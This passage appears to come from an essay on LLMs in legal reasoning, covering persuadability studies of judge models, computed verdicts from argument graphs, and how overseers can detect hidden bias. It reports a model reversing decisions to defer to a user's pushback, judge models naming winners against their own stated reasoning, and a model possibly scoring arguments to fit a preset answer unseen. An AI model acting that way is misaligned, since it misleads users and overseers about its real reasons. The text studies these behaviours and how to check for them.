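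A low win rate for the stronger advocate can mean that a model is hard to sway or that it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. The second explanation is probably true of GPT-5-nano, since reversing the order changed more than half of its decisions. The larger models seem to resist because they form their own view of the case. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models and may behave differently.

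Some of this influence is proper, since a judge should be open to persuasion by the parties. Suttle and Lillis therefore tried to separate legal content from style. They had the same model argue both sides, but showed only one side's advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51 to 68 percent, so content matters at least somewhat, but it is still unclear how much style matters.

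Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, little better than chance, so their judgments don't settle whether the judge models' rankings are right. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall, as the judge models did. But neither rated GPT-4o the worst, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive.

Another of their experiments is relevant to lawyers who disagree with a chatbot. Each model acting as judge first decided a case without hearing arguments, then received an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11 percent of the time when it saw only the argument, but 55 percent of the time when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. GPT-5.1 did not show this tendency. When a lawyer persuades a model to change its answer, the lawyer may therefore have found a real flaw, or the model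 may only have deferred to the user. Editing a graph is better in this respect because the formula shows exactly how much each change contributed.

### Would a computed verdict resist fluent writing?

The formula uses only numbers and links, so writing style can't affect it directly, and the order of the arguments doesn't change the result. But the model that supplies the numbers reads the prose. When a claim starts at 0.5 and has one argument on each side, the side with the higher score always wins, so any bias toward polished writing in the model's scores can change the verdict.

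ACAL's clash resolution looks especially vulnerable to persuasion, because a model reads two opposing arguments and picks the stronger, much as the judges in the persuadability study did. The order in which the model reads the arguments could also affect its choice. Clash resolution produced most of ACAL's gain in accuracy.

Making more arguments could also give a verbose model an advantage that has nothing to do with the law. In the persuadability study, five of the 20 judges significantly favoured the advocate who made more arguments and three favoured the one who made fewer. In DF-QuAD, adding an argument to one side always strengthens that side unless the total has already reached its limit, even if the new argument repeats an earlier one in different words.

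No published study seems to have tested whether persuasive writing changes computed verdicts. Suttle and Lillis have released their arguments, so someone could score each one as written and again as a single plain sentence, then compare the verdicts. Until someone does, it is safest to assume that the scorer's bias toward certain writing styles affects the verdict.

A lawyer can reduce the problem by restating each argument plainly, merging duplicates and setting the strengths personally. The verdict is then the lawyer's own, and the model contributes the list of arguments. That list may be the most useful part, since a model told to attack every claim might raise a defeater that the memo leaves out. In *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) similarly think that in complex cases AI works best as a "sparring partner" for experts.

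### Do graphs help people find errors?

No studies appear to have tested whether argument graphs help lawyers detect errors in a model's legal reasoning. Freedman and colleagues and Dejl and colleagues both leave user studies to future work, and Cao and colleagues report none. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, which argues strongly for explaining legal decisions this way, lists empirical validation in judicial settings as an open challenge.

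Studies of other users give mixed results. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the exact step containing a model's error 85.2 percent of the time with an interactive graph, compared with 66.1 percent with ordinary step-by-step text. The time they took did not differ significantly between the two formats. This suggests that such graphs may help people find unsupported inferences, which also occur at a particular step.

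*Graphionale* (2026) tested graphs closer to those in formal argumentation, with conclusions, premises, support and objections. In a study of 204 people, the graphs improved the match between trust and accuracy on verbal reasoning tasks, though people found them more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual reasoning tasks, the graphs worsened that match, yet people found them more engaging and helpful. A lawyer's preference for a graph is therefore weak evidence that it improves this match.

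Missing objections may be the hardest fault for people to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found omissions the hardest to detect. People who agreed with the model's answer were less likely to find errors. A graph drawn only from the memo would not help much, because an omitted defence has no node. Adding model-written attacks might help, if the model generates the missing objection.

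A simple trial would have lawyers review memos containing planted faults, with a graph provided for only some of the memos. Researchers would count the faults the lawyers found and the sound passages they wrongly rejected. Half the memos should reach a conclusion the reviewer is likely to favour, since reviewers scrutinise those least.

### The stated reasons and the real ones

Freedman and colleagues call an ArgLLM's graph a faithful explanation because a fixed calculation derives the verdict from it. When a model explains its verdict in free text, the verdict may not follow from the explanation. Suttle and Lillis noticed that judge models occasionally named a winner contrary to the reasoning they had just given, which computing the verdict from the graph prevents.

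However, the graph faithfully represents only the calculation. It doesn't explain why the model wrote these arguments, or why it scored one 0.6 and another 0.4. The ArgLLMs scoring prompt includes whether the argument supports or attacks the claim. A model already biased towards an answer could therefore score the arguments to fit that answer, and the graph would not show this bias.

Some researchers hold that this doesn't matter in law, where nobody can inspect a human judge's brain either. Cao and colleagues distinguish giving a rational justification from describing a model's internal mechanics, and regard explanation in legal AI as a matter of justification. Linna and Linna, writing from a judge's perspective, require every step to be "justifiable and controllable", so that the parties, appeal courts and the public can examine it. They also require a decision to show how it weighed the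 arguments on each side.

Prakken's objection was that a hidden bias may still decide which of several acceptable answers a model gives. The test with reversed arguments gives some support to this objection. Even the most consistent judge model changed its decision in 11 percent of trials when only the order of the arguments changed. Experienced judges had disagreed about all of these cases, so either side could be reasonably justified. A lawyer who checked one decision might find nothing wrong with it, even though the order of the arguments had determined who won.

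The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows hidden bias on a larger scale. According to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, the tax authorities' algorithm was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters. Even if an official had given each family an accurate reason for the investigation, such as a missing document, checking those reasons one by one would not have revealed that families with a single nationality and the same missing document had not been investigated.

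To find such a bias, an overseer has to compare decisions. They can change a detail that should make no legal difference, such as a name, a nationality or the order of the arguments, and run the case again. If the verdict changes, something other than the stated reasons affected it, even if both justifications are sound. The overseer doesn't need access to the model's internal workings, but does need to guess which details might affect the verdict.

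How much effort this deserves depends on how the model's argument will be used. A lawyer who checks a memo's authorities, tests each step and looks for missing defences can adopt the argument as their own, and its origin then matters little. An agency that lets a model choose between defensible outcomes relies on the choice as well as the reasons, so it should test both.
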